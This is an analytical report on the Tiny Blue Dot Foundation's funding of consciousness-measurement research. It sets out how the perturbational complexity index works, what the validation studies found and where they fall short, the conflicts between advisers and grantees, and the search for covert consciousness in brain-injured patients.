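# Tiny Blue Dot Foundation grants for measuring and detecting consciousness

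## The foundation, its advisers and the projects it paid for

The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation is a private foundation in the United States that has paid for research on measuring consciousness, above all in people whose brain injuries leave them unable to respond. Doctors normally judge consciousness by behaviour. If a patient squeezes a hand on request or answers a question, the doctor can be reasonably sure that the patient is conscious. A lack of response is much harder to interpret, because the brain can generate consciousness without interacting with the outside world, according to *Consciousness and brain complexity*, the James S. McDonnell Foundation's outline of its own grant in the same field. A patient who is paralysed or no longer understands speech may be conscious and give no sign of it.

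A disorder of consciousness is a lasting loss or reduction of consciousness after severe brain injury. A patient in a coma neither wakes nor responds. A patient in the vegetative state, also known as unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, is sometimes awake with open eyes but shows no behavioural sign of awareness. A patient in the minimally conscious state shows slight or inconsistent, but definite, signs. The standard test for telling the last two apart is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), a bedside examination in which an examiner scores responses to stimuli such as sounds, objects and spoken commands. Because the CRS-R relies on these responses, a motor, sensory or language deficit can lead the examiner to misclassify a conscious patient, as Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Validation of TMS-EEG Responses with Functional MRI and EEG* explains.

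Covert consciousness is consciousness that a bedside examination cannot detect, according to the Martinos Center's *Uncovering 'Covert Consciousness' in Brain Injury Patients*. It may be fairly common. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Detecting 'Covert Consciousness' in the ICU With TMS-EEG* reports that the examination may underestimate the level of consciousness in up to 20% of intensive care patients, and the Center for Neurotechnology and Neurorecovery's *Dr. Brian Edlow joins the MGH Research Scholars Class of 2023* gives 15 to 20%. Both estimates come from the hospital of one of the foundation's grantees, and neither covers patients who have been unresponsive for months or years. An underestimate can have serious consequences in intensive care, where doctors and families may decide to end life support based on the examination.

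Most of the grants in this field concern one alternative to the examination, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response with electrodes on the scalp (a combination called TMS-EEG), and calculate how complex the response is. The patient does not have to move or understand anything. Researchers published the index in 2013, before the foundation's first tax filing, so the foundation paid to develop and test PCI, not to invent it.

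### People and money

Elizabeth R. Koch founded the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, whose legal name is Tiny Blue Dot Inc. She also founded or co-founded the publisher Catapult and Unlikely Collaborators, the umbrella for her various ventures. The foundation's chief scientist, Christof Koch, is not related to her. He is a neuroscientist who spent 25 years at the California Institute of Technology and then led the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. According to Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Christof Koch, Ph.D*, he was appointed in 2021 and leads the foundation's overall scientific strategy, while also serving as chief scientist of the Allen Institute's MindScope Program.

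The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation lists three advisers. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, developed integrated information theory (IIT). The theory identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect power, and it inspired PCI. Alexander Bystritsky, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is a former executive of the foundation. He is also chief executive of the company Brainsonix and president of the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. Hartmut Neven runs Google's quantum computing laboratory.

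The foundation has filed as a tax-exempt organisation since fiscal year 2014, when it reported assets of one dollar. ProPublica's *Tiny Blue Dot Inc* summarises the filings up to 2023. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 2016 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
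| 2017 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2018 | 26.9 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 27.2 |
| 2019 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| 2020 | 75.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 96.3 |
| 2021 | 0 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 107.8 |
| 2022 | 0 | 11.6 | 36.8 | 75.3 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 75.8 |

Disbursements and expenses can differ because a foundation may book a grant when it promises the money and pay it later. This seems to have happened in 2018. Expenses exceeded disbursements by $5.6 million and liabilities rose by the same amount. A year later, the foundation had paid out $7.3 million and owed almost nothing. This does not explain 2022, when the difference was $25.2 million but liabilities rose by only about $0.5 million. ProPublica gives no reason for the difference. Grantable's *Tiny Blue Dot Inc*, a commercial database profile which is a lead rather than proof, attributes $36.1 million of that year's expenses to 14 grants. If that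 is right, the money did go to grantees, but it is unclear why the foundation reported only $11.6 million as charitable disbursements.

How much of this money went to consciousness research is also unclear, because ProPublica's summary gives yearly totals but doesn't list recipients. The foundation disbursed $39.2 million in total from 2019 to 2022, the period that covers all the measurement projects with known dates, so it could not have spent more than that on consciousness research in those years.

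### The measurement projects

The foundation's website describes each project but does not give the amounts granted. The University of Milan, where the neurophysiologist Marcello Massimini and his colleagues had helped to devise PCI, is central to the projects. The foundation's *Developing and Disseminating a Reliable Index to Detect Consciousness* describes their task of making the index practical for routine hospital use. It also mentions a shared dataset that several universities were collecting with the foundation's support.

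Mark George's group at the Medical University of South Carolina, in Charleston, worked with the Milan group on two practical obstacles to using PCI. The first was that a measurement took a team of researchers, several hours and at least three computers. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Creating a Simple System for Measuring Consciousness at the Bedside* describes how the two groups fitted the equipment onto a single cart. The second was that doctors measuring PCI in a comatose patient had no reference range from healthy people. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Perfecting a Test of Consciousness* describes a database of 100 awake adults for that comparison.

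Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston had the largest group of projects on people. The neurologist Brian Edlow used PCI with patients who had disorders of consciousness. Patrick Purdon, in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness in Anesthesia*, and Sydney Cash, in *EEG Studies of Anesthesia, Sleep and Epilepsy III*, studied people who lose and regain consciousness. Cash's team could stimulate and record inside the brain because doctors had already implanted electrodes in the epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures. The foundation also lists a project named *Psychometric Properties of the TMS/EEG/PCI Device*. Psychometric properties include reliability, which is whether a test gives the same answer twice.

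The Allen Institute and Wisconsin did the animal work and the theory. The two Wisconsin projects are *Establish Which Brain Regions Constitute the Physical Substrate of Consciousness* and *Estimate the Substrate of Consciousness from the 'Connectome' of the Human Brain*. A connectome is a map of the brain's connections. The three Allen Institute projects are *Studying the Cortico-Thalamic Circuits Underlying Perturbational Complexity Analysis*, *Inferring Consciousness from the Mesoscale Mouse Connectome* and *Measuring Differentiation and Integrated Information*. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the foundation's description.

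| Institution | Leaders | Years | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Milan | Marcello Massimini, with Simone Sarasso, Mario Rosanova and Silvia Casarotto | 3 years | Develop PCI for bedside use and spread it to other centres |
| Medical University of South Carolina, with Milan | Mark George, Philipp Summers, Kevin Caulfield | 4 years | Put a complete PCI system on one cart |
| Medical University of South Carolina, with Milan | Mark George, Philipp Summers, Kevin Caulfield | 3 years | Record PCI in 100 awake adults |
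| Massachusetts General Hospital | Brian Edlow | 2019–2022 | Test whether patients with a high PCI but little behaviour can follow commands in a brain scanner or on EEG |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Patrick Purdon | 2019–2022 | Follow brain networks under propofol, ketamine and other anesthetics |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Sydney Cash | 2019–2022 | Stimulate and record inside the brain during waking, sleep and anesthesia |
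| Allen Institute | Christof Koch, Irene Rembado, Leslie Claar, Shawn Olsen | 2019–2022 | Build a version of PCI for mice and find the circuits behind it |
| Allen Institute | Stefan Mihalas, Dana Mastrovito | 2020–2021 | Relate the wiring of the mouse brain to consciousness |
| Allen Institute | Anton Arkhipov, Saurabh Gandhi | 2020–2021 | Measure how varied the responses of mouse visual cortex are |
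| University of Wisconsin-Madison | — | — | Record what changes in mice as they lose and regain consciousness, and test PCI in rodents |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | — | — | Estimate integrated information from scans of human brain connectivity |

Two other projects only partly belong to this group. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound Pulsation (LIFUP) in Disorders of Consciousness (DoC)* describes an attempt to treat patients by aiming ultrasound at the brainstem, with PCI and the CRS-R used before and after to check for changes. Charleston led the other project, an anxiety study called *Focused Ultrasound of the Right Amygdala for Potentially Treating Anxiety*, with UCLA listed as a partner.

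Tononi also had a three-year grant for work on consciousness in computers, which the foundation describes in *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*. His group compared pairs of small logic-gate systems. In each pair, one system was a simple computer simulating the other. The group argued from IIT that a conventional computer could copy everything a brain does and still have almost no consciousness.

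### From consciousness to the Perception Box

In October 2022, Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2022) said its research aimed to measure and understand "the quantity and quality of consciousness". It also opened its first public call for proposals, which was on a different subject, the Perception Box. This is Elizabeth R. Koch's trademarked term for the beliefs and experiences that filter how a person sees reality. The call asked for ways to "expand the walls" of the box and to measure the effects in the brain. Two years later, when Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2024) announced its third call, it wanted to measure "the operations of Perception Box" instead. The mission stated in Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *About Us* is to develop techniques for modifying the Perception Box, with no mention of detecting consciousness in patients.

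The old and new programmes may be more closely connected than the wording suggests, because Christof Koch's stated aim as chief scientist is to learn how the brain's physical basis for consciousness constrains what people perceive. But the new projects are very different in kind. The first two rounds include studies of heated yoga, breathwork, psychedelics and death anxiety, and compassion between police and Black community members. Grantable lists the ten largest grants of 2024, and none is for detecting consciousness in unresponsive patients. The largest, $2.2 million, went to the Usona Institute for work that included trials of psilocybin for depression. Massachusetts General Hospital is still on the list, but its grant is for the study of heated yoga.

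Each call has offered up to $900,000 per project for at most three years. The foundation chose 11 projects in 2023 and 12 in 2024. In July 2025 it announced $9 million for another 11, most of them on children, adolescents and young adults (Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, 2025). A fourth call followed that September. The latest call closed on October 5, 2026. The foundation caps indirect costs, which cover university overheads, at 15%, according to *Tiny Blue Dot Fndn*, a notice from the University at Albany to its researchers.

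The foundation's reported total for these rounds is higher than its grant limits allow. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2025) stated in September of that year that it had awarded over $40 million to 34 projects since 2023. At the maximum of $900,000 each, 34 projects would come to $30.6 million. Using the $9 million announced in July for the third round, instead of that round's maximum, lowers the limit to $29.7 million, more than $10 million below the reported total. (The same announcement counts 12 projects for 2025, which would make 35 in all, but one more project would not close the gap.) The most likely explanation is that the total includes grants made outside the open calls. The Usona grant could be one of them, though it would cover only about a fifth of the gap. The foundation has not published a breakdown.

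### Advisers who are also grantees

Tononi advises the foundation, and Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Giulio Tononi, M.D., Ph.D* discloses that the foundation currently funds his consciousness research. His interest extends beyond his own grants, because success for PCI would reflect well on the theory that inspired it, and he wrote the book *Sizing up Consciousness* with Massimini, who leads the Milan project.

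Christof Koch also had two roles. He was a leader of the Allen Institute's mouse project from 2019 to 2022 and became the foundation's chief scientist in 2021. ProPublica lists him as director and president from the 2021 filing onward, with pay of $111,604 in 2023. One of the 11 grants of July 2025 went to the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, whose president is Bystritsky, for virtual reality games that teach adolescents to meditate.

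None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. Consciousness research is a small field, so a foundation that wants good advice will tend to ask people whose work it would also want to fund. There is little public information about how the foundation handles this overlap. For its open calls, which began in October 2022, it promises external review in which, as far as possible, reviewers and applicants do not know each other's names. The measurement projects whose dates are known had started by 2020, before these calls. The foundation's pages on its team and on Tononi contain no rule on conflicts of interest and no explanation of who decides when an adviser applies.

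### Which results count as funded

The foundation lists publications under most of its projects, but it did not necessarily pay for the work. Purdon's project ran from 2019 to 2022, but nine of the ten papers listed under it appeared between 2012 and 2018, the earliest before the foundation had filed its first tax return. The Milan list also includes papers from 2018, and four papers appear under both Edlow's project and the ultrasound treatment project. It seems best to read these lists as background to a project, or as a record of what the team is known for.

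A paper from a funded laboratory may not have used the foundation's money. Massimini, for example, also had $600,000 over six years from the James S. McDonnell Foundation. From here on, this report therefore counts a result as funded only if the paper's funding statement names the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation. This rule may miss a few papers whose authors forgot to mention a grant. It also cannot show how much of a study the foundation paid for, since authors often name several funders and rarely say what each one covered.

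## How the perturbational complexity index works and how the grants made it easier to use

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced PCI. Belgian, Italian and European public funders and several private funders paid for the work. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation does not appear in the paper's funding statement.

### From a magnetic pulse to a number

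The operator places a coil against the patient's head and sends about 5,000 amperes through the coil for a few hundred microseconds. The expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the changing magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the cortex near the coil. Neurons there fire and pass the activity on to other areas.

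Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response to each pulse. A single response is too small to pick out from the brain's other activity, so the team repeats the pulse, usually more than 100 times, and averages the recordings. Activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out, leaving the TMS-evoked potential. Casali and colleagues used 60 electrodes and about 150 to 250 pulses.

Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the cortex, so the researchers use a model of the head to estimate, from the scalp voltages, the current at many cortical locations, or sources. They then use a statistical test to check whether the current at each source, at each moment in the first 300 milliseconds, is larger than chance would explain. The results form a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each moment, containing a 1 where the current was larger and a 0 where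 it was not. Finally, the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods that compress computer files, counts how many different patterns of 0s and 1s are needed to describe the matrix.

A response that stays near the coil has a short description because the matrix is nearly all zeros. A response across the whole cortex also has a short description if every area switches on and off together, because the rows are nearly identical and can be described by one row and an instruction to repeat it. The description is long only when many areas respond in different ways and at different times.

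Casali and colleagues showed this in one volunteer, who had a PCI of 0.51 when awake. During non-REM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. When the team raised the field from 90 to 160 volts per metre, the pulse set off a slow wave across much of the sleeping cortex, but PCI rose only to 0.23.

The idea of looking for this combination of spread and variety came from IIT. According to the theory, every experience is unified, meaning it does not split into independent parts, and specific, meaning it differs from a vast number of other possible experiences. The brain activity behind it should therefore be integrated and differentiated. PCI is a practical stand-in for these properties. It does not calculate integrated information, which researchers could do only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions when Casali and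 colleagues wrote. PCI also doesn't depend on the theory's more controversial claims, such as that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness. If PCI works, that supports a link between consciousness and complexity, but a critic of IIT can accept that link and still reject the theory.

The number of patterns depends partly on the size of the matrix and on how many 1s it contains, so the formula corrects for both:

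PCI = c log2(L) / (L H)

Here c is the Lempel-Ziv count, L is the number of entries in the matrix, and H is the entropy of the share p of entries that are active:

H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H is 0 when all the entries are the same and 1 when half are active. A long random sequence with the same share of 1s has about L H / log2(L) patterns. PCI is therefore the number of patterns in the brain's response divided by the number in a random matrix with the same size and amount of activity. For large matrices, a maximally complex response has a PCI of 1.

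In an invented example, a matrix has L = 10,000 and p = 0.1, so H is 0.469 and a random matrix would need about 353 patterns. A brain response that needs c = 160 patterns has a PCI of about 0.45, and one that needs c = 90 has a PCI of about 0.255. Both responses have 1,000 active entries and differ only in how these are arranged. The 0.31 cutoff that researchers now use to separate conscious from unconscious people would correspond to about 109 patterns.

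### Where the cutoff came from

Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 during wakefulness and from 0.12 to 0.31 during non-REM sleep or deep anesthesia. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. The team also tested 20 patients with brain injuries. The six in a vegetative state scored at most 0.31, and the six in a minimally conscious state scored 0.32 to 0.49. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were conscious but could communicate only with their eyes, scored 0.51 to 0.62. The other six had recovered from the minimally conscious state and scored 0.37 to 0.52.

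These groups were small, and unresponsive patients can't confirm whether the index is right. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) therefore first calibrated PCI on 150 people who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anesthesia, during which people can have experiences while cut off from their surroundings. The unconscious conditions were non-REM sleep and anesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. A cutoff of 0.31 sorted all the conditions correctly.

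The team had chosen the cutoff using these same 150 people, so the perfect score probably overstates the index's accuracy somewhat. As a harder test, the team applied the cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate. PCI was high in 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) and in 9 of the 43 patients in a vegetative state. These 9 may have had a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour did not show. The funders of Casarotto and colleagues included the Italian government, the European Union, the Belgian National Fund for Scientific Research, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, but not the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation.

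A team in Moscow then repeated the test with the same type of equipment and the same cutoff. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found a high PCI in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 patients in a vegetative state. The two people who analysed the recordings did not know the patients' diagnoses. This is good evidence that PCI can work outside Milan, but it is not fully independent, because one of the analysts was Silvia Casarotto, the first author of the 2016 study. With only 12 minimally conscious patients, the true detection rate could easily be 70% or close to 100%.

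The two studies agree less well about patients in a vegetative state. In the 2016 study, 13 of the 43 had no measurable response, 21 had a simple response and 9 had a complex one. The formula divides by H, so it becomes unreliable when almost nothing responds, and researchers then set PCI to 0. All the Moscow patients had a measurable response. Sinitsyn and colleagues suggest that this is because few of the Moscow patients had suffered oxygen deprivation, which was common among the 2016 patients with no response. Of the high-PCI patients whose later course was known, six of eight in the 2016 study progressed to the minimally conscious state, compared with one of three in Moscow. These are too few patients to tell whether PCI predicts recovery.

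Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues later reported in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* that PCI values pointed to a capacity for consciousness in all of their minimally conscious patients. They concluded that EEG rhythms recorded without stimulation can be misleading about this capacity.

The Moscow study also shows why PCI is hard to use in a hospital. A session took two and a half to three hours, including fitting the electrodes. Damaged cortex gives no measurable response, so researchers stimulate several healthy sites and keep the highest value. But patients became tired or restless, and the team tested only one site in half of them. Some patients' values may therefore be too low.

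### Tools for recording and calculating

To record a usable response, the operator has to choose the coil's position and angle and the strength of the pulse. According to *Real-Time Artifacts Reduction during TMS-EEG Co-Registration*, a review of the available technology, the results vary with the operator's experience. A badly placed coil can make scalp muscles twitch, masking the brain's early response, or activate the cortex only weakly. Without a live display, the team may discover these problems only when it analyses the data.

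The Milan group's rt-TEP software shows the averaged response while the operator is still adjusting the coil. After a limited number of pulses, the operator can see how strongly the cortex near the coil reacted between 8 and 50 milliseconds, and can move the coil if muscle activity is interfering. Casarotto, Fecchio and colleagues released the software, which works with different EEG amplifiers, in *The rt-TEP tool* (2022). The paper's funding statement lists the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation as a supporter of Massimini, alongside the European Union's Human Brain Project and other public funders.

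The operator still has to use judgement with the live display. In *Bridging the gap to clinical use*, a review of whether TMS-EEG results are repeatable, Bertazzoli, Dognini and colleagues (2025) thought that adjusting the coil in response to the display might reduce the need to clean up recordings afterwards, but might also add variability.

The coil also clicks loudly with every pulse. If the patient hears the click, the brain's response to the sound mixes with its response to the stimulation. Researchers can mask the click by playing noise through earphones, but loud noise is unpleasant. The Milan group's TAAC (TMS Adaptable Auditory Control) shapes the noise to match the click of a particular coil, and Ziemann and colleagues say that noise tailored this way can mask the click at a lower volume.

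Researchers outside the PCI field have also used TAAC. In *The effect of prolonged elbow pain and rTMS on TMS-evoked potentials*, the experimenters adjusted the masking sound until participants could barely perceive the pulse. Unresponsive patients, for whom PCI is intended, cannot give this feedback, so it is harder to know whether the masking has worked for them. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *rt-TEP (Real-Time TMS-Evoked Potential)* presents TAAC as a product of the Milan project and lists the 2022 paper on it by Russo and colleagues, but this alone does not establish that the foundation funded TAAC.

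The same page describes work with Nexstim, a Finnish company that makes navigation systems for magnetic stimulation. Such a system tracks the coil against a scan of the patient's brain, which helps the operator avoid damaged areas and return to the same spot in a later session. The plan was to build rt-TEP into Nexstim's system so one device would show both the coil's position and the brain's response. The team demonstrated the combination live at a brain stimulation conference and was also working on software to calculate PCI automatically during the session. The page describes the single device as a future result of the collaboration.

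Comolatti and colleagues published a faster calculation, PCIst, in 2019, in another paper that the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation only lists under its Milan project. PCIst reduces the signals from all the electrodes to a few main components, without estimating cortical sources, and then counts how often these components change state after the pulse. Its values are on a different scale from PCI's and can be far above 1, so the 0.31 cutoff does not apply.

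According to EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research software, PCIst takes less than a second to compute and was as accurate as the original index in recordings from 108 healthy people and 108 patients with brain injuries. It also works with electrodes inside the brain. In nine patients who received small electrical pulses through such electrodes, complexity was lower when they were asleep than when they were awake. EBRAINS's *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index* provides a notebook that takes users through the calculation of the original index, but they have to estimate the cortical sources first.

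### Reference values and repeatability

The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation says the funded laboratories installed similar equipment before they started collecting data for a planned database of 100 awake adults. The database would mainly show what normal results look like on that equipment. It would not by itself provide a better cutoff, because the 2016 benchmark was already larger and included unconscious people. The foundation's page describes the collection as under way and lists no publications from it.

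Kevin Caulfield, one of the leaders of the database project, and his colleagues also carried out a test-retest study, in which researchers measure the same people more than once. A database of single recordings shows how much PCI differs between healthy people, but doctors also need to know how much one person's PCI varies from day to day, which single recordings can't show. In the 2013 data, the highest score in the vegetative state and the lowest in the minimally conscious state were only 0.01 apart, so a small measurement error could move a patient across the cutoff. The foundation's page on the database includes no figures for repeatability and no information about whether the foundation paid for Caulfield's study.

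The wider evidence on repeatability is mixed. A review by Bertazzoli and colleagues found 18 studies of how well TMS-evoked potentials repeat, mostly in young and healthy people, and none tested PCI. People ranked in much the same order from one session to the next on the part of the response after about 80 milliseconds, but less consistently on the earlier part. Few studies measured how much an individual's values change between sessions. The reviewers consider this less important for diagnosis than for following a patient over time. They may underestimate its importance for PCI, where the diagnosis depends on a fixed cutoff and many patients score close to it.

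### What the response contains

High repeatability can be misleading because the later part of the response overlaps with the brain's reactions to the coil's click and the sensation on the scalp, and these reactions may repeat very well. One of the 18 studies compared real stimulation with a sham version meant to imitate the experience without stimulating the cortex. From 90 milliseconds onward, the pattern across the scalp was highly repeatable in both. It became less repeatable when the researchers removed the sensory reactions.

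*Identifying site- and stimulation-specific TMS-evoked EEG potentials* compared real and sham pulses at three sites. Over the parietal cortex, the average response reached 12.9 microvolts with real pulses and 12.5 with sham ones. At the other two sites, the sham response was more than three quarters as large as the real one. The response patterns differed at first, but from about 100 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse they were very similar in all conditions. *Evoked EEG Responses to TMS Targeting Regions Outside the Primary Motor Cortex* describes how results like these have led to a dispute over how far TMS-evoked potentials reflect direct activation of the cortex.

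The timing matters for PCI. In Casali and colleagues' data, the difference in PCI between conscious and unconscious people emerged mainly between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the pulse, and PCI in awake people continued to grow after 100 milliseconds. Some of the complexity in a healthy person's response may therefore come from hearing and feeling the pulse. If so, a conscious patient who is deaf could score lower than expected, and PCI would depend on the senses more than its inventors intended.

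Casali and colleagues argue that noise and muscle activity hardly affect PCI, because it counts only activity that the pulse causes. That argument works for random interference, but averaging doesn't remove the reaction to the click that comes with each pulse. Recordings from inside the brain address this problem better, because electrical pulses through implanted electrodes make no click and complexity still fell during sleep, although only nine patients took part.

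In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) found a high PCI in unresponsive people under ketamine who later described vivid dreams. Under propofol and xenon, PCI was low and people had nothing to report. Attention to the coil seems unlikely to explain the high values under ketamine, though the brain may still process sounds in that state. Overall, the sensory objection casts more doubt on exactly what PCI measures than on its ability to tell waking from sleep or anesthesia.

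Ziemann and colleagues recommend navigation and describe live displays and noise masking as ways to get better recordings. The Milan tools address the same problems as these methods. Ziemann's colleagues on the paper include Massimini, Casarotto and several people who also wrote the repeatability review. They also warn that if two groups of people have different artefacts (signals that do not come from the brain's direct response), researchers may mistake this for a difference between the groups' brains.

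### Low complexity in conscious people

*Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2026) reports PCIst measurements from 28 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 27 healthy people of similar age. The patients averaged 20.1, which was 29% lower than the healthy group's average of 28.2. The authors suggest that the lower value reflects damage to conscious abilities such as attention and working memory.

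People with early Alzheimer's disease are plainly conscious, so the result does not show that they are 29% less conscious. The disease may make the response less complex by damaging connections in the cortex, without making experience any fainter. It also shrinks the brain, which can leave the cortex farther from the coil and weaken the stimulation. The study makes it risky to treat PCIst as a scale of how conscious someone is. It does not refute the use of a cutoff, because group averages do not show whether any patient scored as low as an unconscious person.

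Defenders of PCI can reply that its main use in unresponsive patients is to find people with a high value. Casali and colleagues warned that PCI may be inaccurate when the pulse hits damaged cortex, and a patient whose brain shows no response to the pulse has not really been tested. On this view, a high value is evidence of a capacity for consciousness, but a low value is much weaker evidence that the capacity is absent. The Alzheimer's result fits this view well and is another reason not to treat a low PCI as proof that a patient is unconscious, especially when the brain is badly damaged.

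Sinitsyn and colleagues report that a recent guideline on disorders of consciousness included PCI as an aid for telling the minimally conscious state from the vegetative state, but gave it only modest weight. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's pages on the Milan tools and the database do not report that any regulator has approved PCI as a diagnostic test. The foundation describes a practical test for predicting recovery from coma as a hope for the future. In 2025, Bertazzoli and colleagues judged TMS-EEG as a whole to be "still far from achieving clinical standards".

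## Looking for covert consciousness in unresponsive patients

Researchers have two main ways to look for consciousness in a patient who shows no sign of it. They can measure PCI, which requires nothing of the patient. Or they can ask the patient to imagine an action, such as opening and closing a hand, and check whether the brain responds, using EEG or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to active parts of the brain.

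### Imagining an action on request

In an early case, published in 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman in a vegetative state after a traffic accident to imagine playing tennis and walking through her house while they scanned her brain. McDonough (2026), in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*, describes how her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Volunteers who heard the same key words without being told to imagine anything did not show the pattern, so her response was probably not an automatic reaction to the words. Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert consciousness*, describe a later study of 54 patients in which five could change their brain activity on request and one answered yes-or-no questions that way.

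*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded to commands on fMRI or EEG. More than half of those 60 were in a minimally conscious state, so the bedside examination had already found some awareness in them, although people often cite the 25% as the share of unresponsive patients who are covertly conscious. The published percentages imply that about 28 of the roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state (20%) responded to commands on fMRI or EEG. The response rate also varied between centres, from 2% to 45%, partly because they recruited different patients and used different tasks.

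The tasks miss many conscious people. Of the 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed. Patients must sustain the task for minutes, which takes attention and short-term memory as well as language. Some healthy volunteers also fail. When the centres tried out their methods on small groups of volunteers, between 70% and 100% passed. fMRI and EEG results also agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate between sessions, or that the two methods measure different things.

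A pass is much more informative than a fail, because the centres set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, accepting that they would miss more patients.

PCI seems to miss far fewer conscious patients than the tasks do. Aubinet and colleagues put its miss rate at 5%, based on the minimally conscious patients of the 2016 study, compared with 62% for the tasks. These figures come from different patients, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The tasks are also harder to pass, since someone can be conscious without being able to follow instructions. PCI can still miss conscious patients, for example when the cortex under the coil is damaged or the patient is drowsy during the recording. It also cannot show whether a patient understands speech, while passing an imagery task clearly shows that they do.

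### Comparing PCI with ordinary EEG

Most hospitals can already record the EEG without stimulation, which is cheaper. Doctors look for alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles per second), typical of relaxed wakefulness, and delta waves (below 4 cycles per second), typical of deep sleep. *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) compared these rhythms with PCI in 39 minimally conscious patients and 39 healthy people.

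Ten patients had a mildly abnormal EEG, 22 a moderately abnormal one and seven a severely abnormal one dominated by delta waves, a pattern more common in the vegetative state. All seven, and about half of the 22, had more delta and less alpha activity than any of the healthy people. Yet every patient had a PCI above the 0.31 cutoff, and PCI did not differ between the three groups. The team attributes this mismatch to slow waves from tissue near an injury, which can dominate the scalp recording while much of the remaining cortex still works together. Averaging the responses to many pulses removes these waves because they are not synchronized with the pulses.

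The score of 39 out of 39 is higher than the 2016 result, but it is not an independent estimate of how many conscious patients PCI detects. Of the 40 patients the team recruited, 28 had also been in the 2016 study, and the two minimally conscious patients who scored low in that study can't both be among the 39 unless the new analysis changed their scores. The comparison also included no patients in a vegetative state, so it can't show how often PCI is high in someone who is unconscious.

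Within the minimally conscious group, PCI was unrelated to the CRS-R score and could not distinguish patients with more evidence of following commands from those with less. Like the Alzheimer's results, this counts against treating PCI as a graded measure of consciousness.

The paper's funding statement lists the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, whose money supported Massimini, according to the preprint by Casarotto and colleagues. Other funders include the European Union and the Italian health ministry. The team adjusted the coil using rt-TEP, software that the foundation also supported.

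### The project in Boston

Edlow's project at Massachusetts General Hospital, which ran from 2019 to 2022, was designed to combine PCI with the imagery tasks. According to Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Validation of TMS-EEG Responses with Functional MRI and EEG in Patients*, the team used the CRS-R, task-based fMRI, task-based EEG and TMS-EEG. The hypothesis was that, if PCI was accurate, patients whose PCI suggested more consciousness than their behaviour did might also follow commands in the imagery tasks.

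Agreement between the methods would be strong evidence, because PCI and the tasks depend on such different abilities. Disagreement would be hard to interpret, because conscious patients can fail the tasks. If those with a high PCI failed 62% of the time, as the patients who visibly followed commands did, there would be about a 9% chance that all five patients in a group failed. Patients with no behaviour might well fail more often. A small study could therefore find no agreement even if PCI was right about every patient.

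The foundation lists seven publications under the project, and none is mainly about this comparison. Two describe the Milan group's recording tools, one examines the Glasgow Coma Scale (a simpler bedside score), and one is about the cortex around focal injuries in awake people. The other three discuss recovery, prognosis and the ethics of clinical trials. In 2025, Aubinet and colleagues, including Edlow, Massimini and Christof Koch, wrote that experiments were still under way to measure the overlap between patients with high complexity and patients who pass imagery tasks. Three years after the project ended, its main question therefore seems to have had no published answer.

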